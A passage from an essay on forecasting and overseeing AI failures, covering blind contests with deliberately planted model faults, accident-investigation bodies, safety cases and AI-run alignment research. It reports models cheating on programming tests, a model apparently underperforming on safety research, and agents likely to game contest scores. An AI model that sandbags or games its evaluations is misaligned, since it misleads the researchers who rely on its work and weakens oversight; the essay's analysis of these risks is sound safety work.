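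A contest would require little from a developer beyond the measurements it probably makes already. The developer would be more reluctant to describe its training, which competitors would like to know about. Contestants could sign confidentiality agreements, although this would keep some good teams out. A more fundamental objection is that a contest rewards forecasts of common, visible failures, so a method could win every round and still be useless for predicting rare or hidden ones.

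Organisers could partly answer this by deliberately training faults into some models but not others, then sending identical copies of every model to several laboratories without saying which are faulty. If five laboratories all reported a misbehaviour rate of 5 to 7 percent for one model and 20 to 22 percent for another, the test could distinguish the two. If their results for each model ranged from 5 to 22 percent, a result from one laboratory would be unreliable.

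The organisers should plant each fault in several ways, because detection tools that work on one kind of training often fail on another. They would also need a new set every year or so to keep up with new models. Small open models are cheap to train and copy, so the organisers would mostly need time. But a planted fault may differ from one that arises by accident. Models from real incidents would make better specimens, if the companies had kept them.

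### Investigators and safety cases

The Comet inquiry had a government laboratory, a complete aircraft to test to destruction, and public hearings at which the designers had to explain their reasoning. The outside investigators at OpenAI had nothing comparable. A body like the American air-accident board, which Barkett and colleagues propose, would provide much of what they lacked. To be useful, it would need the legal right to run the model, read the training records and question staff. It should also decide for itself which details to withhold from its reports.

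Some steps in this direction are under way. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can limit them when the findings become awkward.

A body that handled ten incidents a year as large as the Hugging Face attack would spend about $4 million on computing just to read the transcripts, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Most people who understand the newest models have worked for those companies and may own their shares. Employees might also write less down if investigators can read everything. Keeping the evidence out of lawsuits might reduce this problem, but would make it harder for victims to get compensation.

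None of these measures would make a developer depend on a good forecast. Aircraft designers needed crack-growth calculations because the Air Force required them from 1974. Safety cases could create the same need in AI. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

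According to the MIRI essay, companies in mature industries also routinely tell decision-makers the residual risk, meaning what remains after all precautions. A well-run refinery accepts roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard will kill one person. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. The essay's author knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate, though in a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 to 10 percent. That figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is so large that a more careful one would probably not close it.

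A regulator could require every safety case to cite forecasts made by a method already tested in blind contests. The developer would have to state how far the new model lies outside the range of those tests. Without a tested forecast, the developer would have to accept tighter limits on the model, such as no internet access or human approval for each important action. These limits would provide a safety margin, as extra thickness does in a boiler, and a developer that wanted to remove them would have a reason to pay for better forecasts.

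This would be the most expensive of the proposals, because it could delay every major release, and a developer in a country without the rule would gain an advantage. Companies might also write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. Even a company that writes one honestly could not calculate the chance of an AI takeover from the rate at which models cheat on programming tests. It should state this limit and give the rest of its argument in words, without a reassuringly small number.

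### Research done by AI

AI systems might do much of this research themselves. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. A critic in the steam-engine essay calls this an untried way to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, and adds that the more work people hand over to AIs, the harder it is to tell whether that work is going well.

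AI agents are already good at part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up repairs once someone has found a failure and a way to measure it, but weaker evidence about hidden failures or whether the repairs would work on much larger models.

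Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Coin tosses would do that well about 4 percent of the time, so even the best result is only modest evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The experts' choices may be wrong too, since nobody yet knows which proposals will work.

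In 2022 Christiano expected that people would find it much easier to check AIs' research than to produce it. The *TASTE* results do not refute this, because the models were judging plans, not finished work. But choosing a plan matters a great deal. In the mid-1950s, tireless assistants could have filled Basquin's tables in a few weeks and measured the Charpy energy of every steel in America, but they might not have helped anyone see that Irwin's quantity was the one to pursue.

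The assistants may also have faults of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model does worse safety work than it can, researchers who rely on it have a hidden flaw in their research, and may mistake the model's poor results for a sign that the problem is hard.

Prediction contests could make automated research more useful, because they would give AI agents a clear target. Agents could propose thousands of measurements and test them on past models. Some measurements would fit those models by luck, and some agents would probably find ways to cheat on the score. A forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet would be much harder to cheat on, as long as the agents making the forecast have no part in training the model.
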